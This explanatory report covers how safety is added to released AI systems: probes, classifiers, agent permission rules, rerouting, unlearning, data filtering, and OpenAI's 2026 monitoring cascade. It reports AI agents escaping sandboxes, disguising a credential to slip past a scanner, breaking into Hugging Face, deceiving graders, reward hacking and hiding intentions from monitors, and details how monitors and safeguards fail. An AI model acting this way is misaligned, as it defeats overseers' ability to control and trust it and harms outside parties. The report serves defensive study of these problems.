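The reduction in computation is large and well supported. Anthropic puts the final system's overhead at roughly 1% on traffic to Claude Opus 4. This figure is not strictly comparable with the earlier 23.7%, which was measured for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That model takes less computation to run, so the same filter adds a larger percentage. The table avoids this problem by comparing the filters with each other, and the final system uses less than a twentieth of the computation of the first design.

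In the comparison by Cunningham and colleagues, refusals fell by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%. Anthropic's headline figure is an 87% fall, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but its starting rate comes from the 2025 study. The final system refused slightly more than either of the two intermediate designs. Its refusal rate comes from a month-long shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, in which a filter scores real conversations without affecting them.

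The evidence on security is weaker because attackers found so few serious weaknesses. They found one in the final system in about 198,000 attempts. At the two-classifier cascade's rate, the expected number would be between one and two, so the difference could easily be chance. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. No one found one for the cascade without a probe during its contest either, but experts outside the contest later did, using automated tools and considerable effort.

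### How an activation probe works

When a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations, which represent information about the text so far. The model uses these numbers to generate the next token. An activation probe uses the same numbers to estimate whether the text is harmful, so it doesn't have to process the text itself, as a separate classifier would.

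To train a probe, researchers run labelled exchanges through the model and record the activations. They then look for a set of weights that separates the harmful exchanges from the harmless ones. The simplest kind, a linear probe, calculates

score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*

where the *x* values are the activations, the *w* values are the learned weights and *b* is a constant. A standard formula converts the score into a probability between 0 and 1. Training changes only the weights and the constant, so the model's answers stay the same.

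Cunningham and colleagues estimate that such a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token for a model with 27 billion parameters. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations, roughly 21,000 times as many.

Cunningham and colleagues made two changes to the basic method. First, they averaged the score over 16 consecutive tokens during training, so that one unusual token would not cause a flag. Second, they gave most weight in training to the tokens where the probe was most confident of harm. This addressed a problem caused by giving each exchange a single label. If two exchanges begin with the same harmless paragraph but one later becomes harmful, ordinary training pushes the probe's estimate for that paragraph towards 50%, because the same text appears once with each label. With the new weighting, the probe could give the paragraph a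 low score without a penalty, but it received a heavy penalty for a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange.

In the final system, when the probe passes an exchange on to the classifier, the decision combines both scores, weighting the probe's at 55% and the classifier's at 45%. Together, they caught more attacks than either did alone because they tended to make different mistakes. On its own, the probe flagged more harmless scientific questions than the separate classifiers did.

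A probe's weights apply to one model's activations, so a developer who replaces the model has to train a new probe. A separate text classifier can stay in place but still needs retesting.

### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues built their probes to detect when users ask Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's language models, for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard to filter because a security engineer and a criminal may ask nearly the same question about the same flaw. The Gemini probes use activations from one middle layer and check only the input, whereas Anthropic's probe uses every layer and also checks the reply.

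The main problem was long prompts. The researchers trained most of their probes on short prompts, but Gemini accepts prompts of around a million tokens, enough for several large codebases. A simple linear probe that averaged its score over the whole prompt missed 14% of attacks in short prompts and 99% in long ones. A few harmful sentences barely changed the average over so much harmless text.

Taking the highest score anywhere in the prompt solves this problem but can cause false alarms, since a longer prompt has more chances for a harmless token to score highly. One probe of this kind caught every long attack in the test but flagged 44% of harmless long prompts. The researchers chose a design that calculates a weighted average over each run of ten tokens and keeps the highest average. It missed 3% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of harmless long prompts. Training a probe directly on long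 prompts also worked well but cost 22 times as much.

Kramár and colleagues also tested a cascade with two thresholds for the probe's score. The system allows prompts that score below the lower threshold, flags those that score above the upper one, and sends the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify. With about 8% of prompts going to Flash, the cascade made fewer errors than either the probe or Flash alone, though the margins of error were wide, so the ranking is uncertain. The cascade is clearly cheaper than sending every prompt to Flash, because the probe alone cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model.

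The selected probe was much weaker against some kinds of attack. It missed 26% of attacks that developed over several messages and 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten to disguise them. Flash, used as a classifier, missed 14% and 21% of these attacks, respectively. Anthropic's results look better, but the two companies used different tests, and questions about making nerve agents are probably easier to distinguish from ordinary use than questions about hacking. Google has put probes based on this work into versions of Gemini that the public uses.

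### Attackers who adapt

Attackers who know how a defence works and adapt to it have defeated most published defences, according to Nasr and colleagues (2025), whom Kramár and colleagues cite. Kramár and colleagues add that their own methods do not significantly reduce the success of such attacks.

Developers reply that a filter is one layer among several. Sharma and colleagues compare the layers to slices of Swiss cheese, which have holes in different places. When they tested a sample of prompts from their first contest, the attacks succeeded about 14% of the time against Claude's safety training alone, 2% with an input classifier added and 0.5% with both classifiers. The reply is reasonable, but it depends on the layers having different weaknesses, and each added filter brings more false alarms.

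Layers also give a developer time to repair one of them. On 12 June 2026, the US government placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company suspended both for all users because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The Decoder, a technology news site, attributes the controls to a jailbreak and reports that Anthropic trained a new filter to block the requests involved. Fable 5 returned worldwide with the filter on 1 July. According to The Decoder, the filter also rejects harmless programming tasks more often.

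### Checking an agent's actions

Ordinary software between an agent and its tools can check each proposed action against fixed rules, without having to recognise harmful language. The online shop can add such rules because it controls the refund tool and the order database.

A permission list sets out which tools an agent may use and with what inputs. Anything not on the list is forbidden. The shop could let the assistant look up orders only for the customer who has logged in, change an address only before dispatch, and send refunds only to the card that paid for the order. Under the last rule, a thief who completely deceived the assistant still couldn't have a refund sent to a different account. The shop should enforce these rules in the tools themselves, because a model may fail to follow a rule that appears only in its system prompt.

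Spending limits cap the damage from actions that the list allows. A limit on each payment is not enough. Even with the shop's limits of €200 per refund and €5,000 an hour, a thief could collect 24 refunds of €199 in an hour, totalling €4,776. A daily limit for each customer would prevent this. The payment software has to keep the running total, since a new chat may start without a record of the earlier ones.

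Human approval takes staff time. If the shop pays 300 refunds a day and each approval takes two minutes, approving them all would take ten hours, while approving only the 30 largest would take one hour. Reviewers are also more likely to check a short list carefully, since someone who approves hundreds of similar requests may stop reading them.

The person approving a refund should see the actual amount, order and recipient, taken directly from the proposed tool call. A summary written by the agent could repeat a thief's false story. The shop also needs a rule for requests that nobody answers. For payments, it is safer to reject the request after a set time.

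Fixed rules still produce errors. A customer who is owed €250 has to wait for a member of staff, and someone who falsely claims that a €150 parcel never arrived can get a refund without breaking any rules.

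## What can be changed inside a released model?

Instead of adding filters, which leave a model's parameters unchanged, a developer can change the model itself, either by training it further or by altering its internal states while it runs. The change works wherever the model runs, even without the filters, and usually adds little or no computation to each reply. The online shop doesn't have its model's parameters, so it would have to ask its supplier to make the change or switch to an open-weight model.

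### How representation rerouting works

Safety training usually teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, but the model can often still write the harmful answer if an attacker gets past the refusal. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) proposed representation rerouting, which disrupts the internal states that arise when a model writes harmful text. They reasoned that these states depend on the harmful answer and not on the attack that produced it, so a developer would not need to know the attack in advance.

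The training needs a set of harmful examples and a set of harmless ones. For the harmful set, the researchers had a language model without safety training write short harmful requests and answers, then removed any that closely resembled their test questions. If a model already refuses well, a harmful request puts it into a refusing state, and the training would disrupt the refusal. For these models, the researchers removed the requests and kept the harmful answers. The harmless set contained ordinary conversations and prompts from a test of excessive refusal. For Llama 3, one of the two models they changed, they added examples of correct refusals so that it would keep refusing.

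During training, two copies of the model read the same text. One copy stays frozen, and the other has a small trainable adapter. Call the frozen copy's activations at a given layer *h*₀ and the adapted copy's activations *h*. On harmful text, the training reduces this quantity:

rerouting loss = max(0, cos(*h*₀, *h*)), where cos(*h*₀, *h*) = (*h*₀ · *h*) / (‖*h*₀‖ ‖*h*‖)

The cosine measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Suppose a layer had only two activations and the frozen copy produced (3, 4). If the adapted copy produced (4, 3), the cosine would be 0.96, and training would keep lowering it. If the adapted copy produced (4, −3), the cosine would be 0 and training would stop lowering it, because the max function treats any cosine below 0 as 0. A real layer has thousands of activations,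 but the calculation is the same.

On harmless text, the training reduces the distance between the two copies' activations, which keeps the adapted model close to the original:

retain loss = ‖*h*₀ − *h*‖

The total loss combines the two, with weights that change during training:

total loss = *α*(1 − *t*/(2*T*)) × rerouting loss + *α*(*t*/(2*T*)) × retain loss

Here *t* is the current training step, *T* is the total number of steps and *α* sets the overall strength. For Llama 3, Zou and colleagues used an *α* of 10 and 150 steps. The rerouting loss therefore starts with a weight of almost 10 and the retain loss with a weight of almost 0. Halfway through, the weights are 7.5 and 2.5, and at the end both are 5. Training focuses on disrupting the harmful states at first, then gradually puts more weight on protecting the harmless ones.

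The adapter uses low-rank adaptation, a standard technique that leaves each large parameter matrix *W* unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, giving *W* + *BA*. If *W* has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while two thin matrices with a shared dimension of 16 hold about 131,000, less than 1% as many. Zou and colleagues put adapters in every layer up to the 20th and compared activations at layers 10 and 20. Training took 20 minutes on one A100, a data-centre graphics chip.

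### The original results

Zou and colleagues tested two small open-weight models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, on HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests and attacks. One test used the plain requests, and nine used different attacks. For comparison, they also tested another team's version of Mistral that had undergone adversarial training, in which a developer repeatedly attacks a model and trains it to resist.

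| | Mistral, original | Mistral, adversarial training | Mistral, rerouting | Llama 3, original | Llama 3, rerouting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests that succeeded | 57.8% | 16.5% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| Average success over all ten tests | 76.7% | 31.7% | 9.8% | 38.1% | 3.8% |
| Success of the best attack | 95.0% | 68.7% | 23.3% | 91.2% | 9.6% |
| Conversation score, out of 10 | 7.60 | 6.00 | 7.53 | 8.05 | 8.00 |
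| Harmless requests refused | 2.0% | 10.6% | 3.4% | 2.2% | 6.2% |

Adversarial training did better than rerouting against the attack it had trained on, which succeeded 7.8% of the time compared with 11.2% for rerouting, but it did much worse on average. A real attacker can choose the method that works best, so the row for the best attack is more informative than the average. Under that attack, Mistral with rerouting still complied with nearly a quarter of the requests.

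The refusal figures come from 500 real, non-toxic conversations. Llama 3 refused about 11 of them before rerouting and 31 afterwards, an increase of four percentage points. That is roughly ten times the increase from Anthropic's 2025 filters on its own traffic. The comparison is loose because the conversations differed and the filters covered only chemical weapons, but a company with many customers would notice a rise of that size.

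Rerouting also reduced harmful actions. The researchers wrote 100 requests for harmful tool calls, such as sending a scam email. Llama 3 complied with 58% of them before rerouting and 8% afterwards. When the software forced the model to begin its reply with a tool call, the figures were 82% and 14%. The model's score on ordinary tool use rose slightly, from 74.8 to 76.0. These requests were openly harmful, though, so rerouting would probably do little to stop the shop's assistant from paying a thief who asks politely.

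Protection depends on the training examples. Zou and colleagues trained versions on one category of harm at a time. Each version worked well in its own category, but a version trained on a narrow category such as cybercrime protected less well against other harms. The researchers designed the method for single questions and answers and did not claim that it would remain effective over a long conversation.

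A rerouted model can respond to a harmful request with incoherent text instead of a polite refusal. The researchers suggest adding a probe that recognises the disrupted state, stops the reply and displays a proper message. They also tested a probe as an alternative to rerouting, with thresholds set so that both methods refused about as many harmless requests. Across five tests on Mistral, attacks succeeded 14.3% of the time against the better of two probes and 11.2% against rerouting. On Llama 3, the figures were 6.8% and 3.1%. The attackers did not know about the probe, so these results probably overstate how well it protects the model. A developer who wants an easily reversed change might still accept the weaker protection, since a probe does not change the model's parameters.

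### Later evaluations

Two outside researchers, Schwinn and Geisler (2024), argued in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* that the original paper may have overestimated the method's robustness. The 2025 finding that adaptive attackers defeat most published defences is another reason to treat the table as a best case.

Rerouting did better in research on tampering, where someone with a copy of the model retrains it to remove its safeguards. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that rerouting resisted tampering better than the other methods tested in a 2025 comparison by Che and colleagues, and therefore uses it as its standard of comparison. O'Brien and colleagues applied rerouting to a 6.9-billion-parameter model, with texts on dangerous biology as the harmful set, and then trained the model further on ordinary Wikipedia articles. Rerouting quickly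 stopped working, even though the new training data had nothing to do with biology.

That is a serious weakness in a retrofit, because companies often fine-tune models (train them further on a smaller set of examples). If the shop hosted a rerouted open-weight model and fine-tuned it on old customer chats to teach it the shop's tone, the training could remove the safeguard without anyone noticing. The shop would have to repeat the safety tests, and possibly the rerouting, after every round of training.

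### Further safety training

The most common change after release is more standard safety training. The developer collects requests that the model handled badly, pairs them with better replies, and trains the model on the pairs. Alternatively, people or another model compare replies, and the developer trains the model to produce replies like the preferred ones.

This training often changes only the first few tokens of a reply, according to research cited in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026). A model may learn to begin with a refusal but still tend to continue a harmful answer once it has started one. The tests by Zou and colleagues fit this account. An attack that gets the model past the opening of its reply succeeded 95% of the time against the original Mistral and 85% against the original Llama 3, even though Llama 3 refused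 most plain requests. Fine-tuning on harmless data can also wear away ordinary safety training, as it does with rerouting.

In latent adversarial training, the developer disturbs the model's internal states in ways chosen to produce bad behaviour, and trains the model to behave well despite the disturbance. O'Brien and colleagues added this to rerouting and found that the combination performed about as well overall as rerouting alone, and resisted some attacks made through the prompt somewhat better.

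### Steering a model while it runs

Steering changes the activations during use and leaves the parameters alone. The developer runs pairs of contrasting prompts through the model, such as harmful and harmless requests, and looks for a direction in the activations that separates them. While the model is answering a user, the software adds that direction to the activations at one or more layers:

*h*′ = *h* + *c* × *v*

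Here *v* is the direction and *c* is the strength of the push. A developer can add steering without any training, adjust it by changing *c*, and switch it off immediately. However, a fixed push affects every reply, including replies to harmless questions, unless the developer adds a rule for when to apply it.

Steering can also work against safety. Zou and colleagues used it as one of their nine attacks. Steering the original Llama 3 away from refusal raised its compliance with harmful requests from 12.4% to 91.2%. After rerouting, the same attack succeeded 8.7% of the time. Someone who holds an open-weight model can therefore switch off a steering safeguard or steer the model away from refusal. Only the developer has that access to a hosted model, so steering suits hosted models better.

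### Unlearning

Unlearning aims to remove a particular ability or body of knowledge from a trained model. One method, called RMU, resembles rerouting but pushes the activations on dangerous text towards a fixed random direction *r*, by reducing

‖*h* − *αr*‖

where *α* is a large constant. Zou and colleagues say that *α* needs extensive tuning, and when they tried RMU's loss in their own training it failed to converge.

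O'Brien and colleagues write that existing unlearning methods are open to attack, prone to serious side effects and hard to evaluate. Fine-tuning can undo safeguards designed to resist tampering, often within a few hundred steps. To explain this, they cite Jain and colleagues (2023), who found that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying abilities and usually adds a thin "wrapper" on top. A little more training can bring the hidden ability back. A successful unlearning test may therefore show only that the model has stopped displaying the knowledge.

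### Preferences from the start of training

A developer could avoid the wrapper problem by building safety in earlier. Language models learn most of what they know in pretraining, a long first stage in which they learn to predict text. Several groups have compared safety measures introduced during pretraining with measures added afterwards. These experiments varied the stage of training, not how long a model had been in use, and none of the models was part of a working product. They are still relevant to how deeply a retrofit can change a model, because any training after release also comes after pretraining.

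Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, trained models with 124 million parameters, very small by current standards, on 3.3 billion tokens. They aimed to avoid offensive text, avoid revealing personal information, and write Python code that followed a style guide. In their most successful method, a scoring program put a "good" or "bad" marker before each sentence or line of the training text. The model learned from all the text and learned to tell the two kinds apart. When using the model, the researchers prompted it with the "good" marker.

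They compared this with ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning on the same kind of feedback, keeping the total number of tokens about the same.

| When the feedback was used | Items of personal information per 1,000 characters |
|---|---|
| Throughout training | 1.3 |
| In the second half only | 1.8 |
| In the last tenth only | 2.3 |

The second row is the closest to a compute-heavy retrofit. Even after the researchers used as many tokens for the repair as for the original training, the model still produced about 40% more personal information than one trained with feedback throughout. The models trained with feedback throughout also withstood attack for longer. An automated attacker needed ten rounds to make such a model reveal as much as a fine-tuned model did after one round.

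However, the early-trained model had received more feedback as well as earlier feedback, and Korbak and colleagues link the result to the amount. They also left out reinforcement learning, then a leading way to fine-tune on human preferences, because they did not get competitive results with it. A better method for late training might have narrowed the gap. On the other hand, even the last tenth of training is a large share for fine-tuning, since the projects they cite used between 0.1% and 1.6% of the training budget.

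### Rewriting the training data

*Safety Pretraining* (2025) applied the idea to larger models, though still with fewer than 2 billion parameters. The researchers used a language model to rewrite harmful web pages, keeping the information but adding an explanation of the danger. One of their instructions was to write a conversation in which a parent explains to a middle-school child why certain ideas are sensitive. They turned the most harmful passages into requests followed by refusals, and they scattered a warning tag through harmful text so that the model would learn to associate the two.

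Sam and colleagues, a group that overlaps with the earlier one, then studied when these measures should begin. They trained four models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. In three of them, they introduced the rewritten and tagged data at the start, after 20% of training or after 60%. The fourth was trained only on safe text. All four later received the same standard safety training.

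Starting later sometimes produced a safer model than starting earliest. With ordinary text generation, the models that started at 20% or 60% were the safest, both straight after pretraining and after later safety training. The model that had seen only safe text was the least safe straight after pretraining. After the researchers fine-tuned the models on harmless maths problems, the one that had started at about 20% was the safest.

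The results changed when the researchers used the warning tags. Their software drafted several continuations at once and discarded those most likely, by the model's own estimate, to lead to a tag. This worked best in models trained with the tags from the beginning. The safeguard is applied at run time but depends on a decision made in pretraining, so a developer cannot simply add it to a model that was never trained with the tags.

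Early measures did not appear to make the models less capable. Average scores on seven standard tests ranged from 37.2% for the earliest start to 35.6% for the start at 60%. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which also adds artificial documents to the training text, reports only a marginal effect on general ability. It describes the method as a complement to later safety training.

The study's design limits how far Sam and colleagues' findings apply to released models. Their models were trained only on safe text before the measures began, so even those that started the measures late had no harmful behavior to unlearn. A released model has usually already been trained on a great deal of harmful text. The models that started late were also trained on less of the rewritten data, though the researchers point out that more of it did not consistently make a model safer.

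### Filtering out dangerous knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues tested the simplest early measure, leaving dangerous material out of the training data. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, some on the full data and some on data without documents related to biological weapons. A keyword list flagged suspicious documents. The strictest version removed all of them, about 8% of the pretraining documents. In a milder version, the researchers used a classifier to check the flagged documents in the last part of training and put the harmless ones back. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training.

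Filtering was about as effective as rerouting at withholding knowledge of the removed subjects. Rerouting was slightly better on multiple-choice questions, and filtering was slightly better when the models did not see the answer options. Neither method noticeably reduced the models' general knowledge.

The differences were larger when the researchers tried to restore the knowledge. The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of training on relevant scientific text (about 300 million tokens), more than ten times as much as safeguards added after pretraining could. Training on Wikipedia articles, which had quickly undone rerouting, did not restore the knowledge either. Filtered models probably resist better because they have to learn the subject instead of recovering knowledge they still contain.

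How much protection this gives an open-weight model depends on the attacker. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not many, and that anyone able to run 100 could probably run many more. They think good training data may be harder to get than computing time. The dataset they used for the attack contained only fairly harmless stand-ins for the real information, yet it belongs to a collection that cost over $200,000 to create, including its tests.

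A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone supplies. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions and gave the models a passage containing each answer. The filtered models did well, while models with both filtering and rerouting resisted answering, so a developer whose agent can search the web has a reason to use both. But an attacker who combined retraining with supplied documents got past every defence in the study. O'Brien and colleagues think a filtered model's ability to use supplied information could be useful when the model is hosted, since a company could give trusted biologists a database of sensitive papers and keep it from everyone else.

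Filtering works better for some kinds of harm than others. When O'Brien and colleagues tested models from *Safety Pretraining*, the versions trained on filtered data were not consistently harder to corrupt than the unfiltered ones. They think this is because precise scientific knowledge comes from a few documents, so removing them removes the knowledge. Rudeness or a willingness to help with crime needs no such knowledge, and a model may need to have seen bad behaviour to recognise and avoid it. This is still a hypothesis, but it is consistent with the poor result Sam and colleagues got from safe text alone.

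If the hypothesis is right, the owner of a released model is more likely to succeed in changing how it behaves than in removing what it knows. To get the benefits of filtering, the owner would have to train a new model. Training one of the 6.9-billion-parameter models took about 2.3 × 10²² operations, by a common rule of thumb (six operations per parameter per token). Rerouting a model of similar size took 20 minutes on an A100, which can perform at most about 3.7 × 10¹⁷ operations in that time. That is less than one sixty-thousandth of the computation, not counting the work of preparing examples and testing the result.

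## How is monitoring added to agents already at work?

A developer can add a monitor without changing an agent's model or tools. The developer has to give the monitor access to the agent's trajectory, decide which work it will cover, and arrange for someone to respond to its alerts. OpenAI did this on a large scale in 2026, when it extended monitoring from some of its internal agents to most of them within a few months. This is the best-documented case, though most of the evidence comes from OpenAI itself.

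Only some of these agents were deployed, namely the ones OpenAI's staff use for their own work, mainly through Codex, the company's coding agent. OpenAI also runs agents during reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks, and during evaluations, which test what a model can do. Nobody relies on an agent in training or testing, but it can still have real tools and run on the company's network, and the incident that prompted most of the expansion began in a test.

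### Coding agents inside the company

OpenAI was already monitoring its internal coding agents before that incident. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), its earlier monitoring concentrated on internal use of its most capable models and on their main reinforcement learning runs. OpenAI considered these the riskiest because they could combine an advanced model with tools, sensitive systems and network access. It did not monitor every training run or every other use of a model with tools.

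In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes the early coverage more narrowly, as focused on internal coding "rather than research workloads". The two accounts differ on how much training OpenAI monitored, but in both, some agents had tools and no monitor. Starting with the riskiest work makes sense when monitoring is expensive, as long as the developer knows which work is riskiest.

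### A long-running model, paused and restored

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes problems with a model that could work by itself for very long periods. OpenAI had given some of its staff access to the model earlier that year. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying and sometimes looked for a way around it.

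In one internal evaluation, the model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It was instructed to post the results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service, but it instead followed the contest's rules, which told entrants to post on GitHub, a public website for code. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the environment that was supposed to block outside access, and then published the results. OpenAI quickly withdrew them, but other contestants had already seen the method and used it.

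In another task, the model tried to obtain private solutions that other systems had submitted. An automated scanner blocked the attempt because it contained a login credential, so the model disguised the credential to get it past the scanner. This purpose was explicit in the model's comments to the user and in its chain of thought. The scanner checked one action at a time and missed the disguised credential, but anyone reading the whole record would have seen the plan.

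OpenAI paused access to the model. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions during long runs, and gave users a better view of what the model was doing. It also added a monitor that checks the trajectory as it develops for signs that the model is bypassing a limit. The monitor also serves as a circuit breaker, since it can pause the session and prompt the user to review it. The user can let the work continue if the alarm was false.

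The online shop has a similar problem, since an address change, a cancellation and a refund may each be within the rules but together look like fraud.

To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misbehaviour, but OpenAI published no counts. It judged everything they missed to be of low severity, though some readers may disagree. In one missed case, the model's commands had stopped responding, so it tried to end every process it had permission to end on the machine. The attempt failed only because the command timed out. The replays were imperfect because the model does not behave the same way every time and OpenAI could not reconstruct each situation exactly.

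OpenAI then restored limited access. By 20 July the model had been back in use for several weeks, and the company had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards. The first version of the monitor was deliberately cautious, and OpenAI has since adjusted it to interrupt people less often.

### The tests that nobody was monitoring

On the day that post appeared, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), all of the agents involved were being tested in internal cybersecurity evaluations, with reduced safeguards. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers also use, took part without its usual filters.

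The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws by itself. Its 898 tasks include 198 that no model had solved in OpenAI's evaluations, and some of those may be impossible. The agents rarely gave up. They began looking for the answers elsewhere and exchanged messages through an internal service meant to supply them with software packages. From 8 July they used a flaw in that service to reach the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face in search of solutions.

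Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face* (2026), a Spanish-language news article, reports that OpenAI acknowledged its misalignment monitors were not active in these evaluations. Misalignment here means behaviour the developer did not intend, such as deception or unauthorised access. A monitor would have had plenty to read, since OpenAI writes in the technical report that the models were "highly explicit" in their chains of thought about trying to deceive the automated graders.

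Ordinary security tools did raise alerts. OpenAI gives this sequence:

| Date in 2026 | What staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | Agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission | The report describes no intervention |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious network activity, which staff traced to ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the test |
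| 5 July | An alert after the agents' activity had knocked out the package service | Staff rebuilt the service and blocked the known flaws, and testing resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual use of internal accounts | OpenAI stopped the test and discovered its link to Hugging Face the next day |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also drew attention to the early signs. The missing monitors are only part of the explanation, because on 27 June staff knew that agents were using the package service as a message board and a route into the network, and they let the test continue. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand how significant the messages were. A better monitor might have given them a clearer warning, but they would still have had to act on it.

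OpenAI already had safeguards that might have helped. Codex includes standing instructions to stay within bounds and an optional automatic reviewer that checks risky tool calls before they run. In preliminary experiments after the incident, the instructions and surrounding software from Codex cut the models' tendency to attack out-of-scope systems by more than 99%. The automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record that OpenAI tested. The company had left such protections out of the tests to measure the models' full abilities, which is reasonable but requires a very secure sandbox.

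### Going back through the old records

After the incident, OpenAI searched the models' reasoning, actions and final outputs in millions of records from past training and evaluation runs. It found that cheating had increased during the training runs that contributed to the incident. In one case, an agent had to recreate a hidden program by testing what it did. The agent instead found a way to read the program and copied it. It earned a reward for this, which reinforced the behaviour during training.

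In one of the training runs for the research model, attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems also became more common. The overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed about the same, but the more serious ones, such as those sharing data, rose sharply. OpenAI could have found these patterns before the ExploitGym test if it had looked for them during training.

The search was possible only because OpenAI had kept the records. A company that stores its agents' trajectories can run a new monitor on past work to find out how long a problem has existed, instead of waiting for it to happen again. OpenAI concedes that it became better at finding these behaviours once it knew from the incident what to search for. Its technical report does not give the cost of the review.

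### Four layers of review

By 18 August, OpenAI required its new monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that gave tools to models at least as capable as Sol. Earlier that month, the company had concluded that Astra, its next major model, might be dangerously good at cyberattacks. It therefore extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, published on 29 October 2026, describes the system in more detail. Like Anthropic's filter, the system is a cascade. It has four automated layers followed by a human response.

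The first layer consists of activation probes, the same kind of small classifier that Anthropic and Google use to filter harmful requests. OpenAI has set them to catch as much as possible, even if that causes many false alarms. It is still studying whether they can detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, so it also sends the next layer a random 5% of the traffic they do not flag.

The value of this sample depends on how often a problem occurs. Suppose a new kind of misbehaviour appears in *n* separate pieces of traffic and the probes miss all of them. If OpenAI selects each piece independently, the chance that at least one reaches the next layer is

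1 − 0.95ⁿ

The chance that a random sample includes at least one case is 5% if there is only one, about 51% if there are 14 and 90% if there are 45. Random sampling is therefore good for finding behavior that many agents share, but it will usually miss something that happens once.

According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* (2026), internal Codex traffic and traffic from reinforcement learning of the most advanced models skip the probes and go straight to the second layer because of the sensitivity of the probes. A language model therefore reviews all of this traffic, which takes more computation but avoids relying on the probes to notice a problem.

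This second layer is a model that reads the agent's recent conversation, chain of thought and tool use. It has the same context that the agent had when it acted, and checks for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate a test. For Codex and the most advanced training runs, it runs at the end of each turn, when the agent finishes a stretch of work, and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to make room for more text. Because a turn can be very long, OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes.

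If the reviewer flags something, an investigating agent takes over. It can read the monitored agent's full history, look up the purpose of the evaluation, and run code in a sealed environment to examine the evidence. OpenAI has two versions of this investigator. One looks for security incidents that may need immediate action, such as an escape from a sandbox, and the other for behaviour that researchers should study.

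The investigator's access to context should reduce false alarms. In a cybersecurity test, an agent is supposed to attack its assigned target, so a record full of attacks may be normal. A monitor needs access to the assignment to determine whether the agent exceeded it.

For sensitive work, the last automated layer compares the agent's record with network logs and other technical data before deciding whether to alert a person. Like the shop's payment logs, this technical data does not depend on the agent's account of what it did.

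The most urgent alerts go to the security and training teams, usually within 15 minutes, according to Diario TI. Under the August rules, the teams should pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that such an alert is false.

### Keeping monitoring separate from training

Because of an earlier experiment, OpenAI avoids using the monitors in training to lower a model's reward when they detect a bad intention in its chain of thought. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that penalising models for "bad thoughts" did not stop most of the misbehaviour. The models learned to hide their intentions instead, which would make a monitor less useful.

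When a training example triggers the monitors, OpenAI leaves the reward unchanged and keeps the example in the training data. The disadvantage is that a model may still be rewarded for behaviour that a monitor has flagged. OpenAI tries to discourage bad behaviour separately, by using other models to score actions during training and by designing better tasks. Even with this separation, it has found that advanced models have gained more control over what their reasoning reveals.

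### What the system covered by October

The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* (2026) and Diario TI describe the monitoring coverage that OpenAI announced on 29 October. The table shows how that coverage had changed for the most capable models (those at least as capable as Astra).

| Work | Status | Monitored before the incident? | Monitored in October? | When an alert can page OpenAI's staff |
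|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff use of Codex | In use | Yes | All traffic | Paging is off |
| Reinforcement learning | Training | Some runs | Every run | At any hour |
| Evaluations | Testing | Not the tests in the incident | Every evaluation | During working hours |
| Customers' agents with tools | In use | Astra was not yet available | Depends on the interface | No routine review by staff |

OpenAI also monitored most of the work of somewhat less capable models, down to those it considered just above GPT-5.5 Thinking.

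OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) assigns different main safeguards to different stages of a model's development and use. During research, OpenAI focuses on containing models in sandboxes. Once staff begin using a model, OpenAI tests its alignment and monitors it closely, and for customers it adds protection against deliberate misuse. Containment complements monitoring because it reduces the damage an agent can do before a monitor raises an alert.

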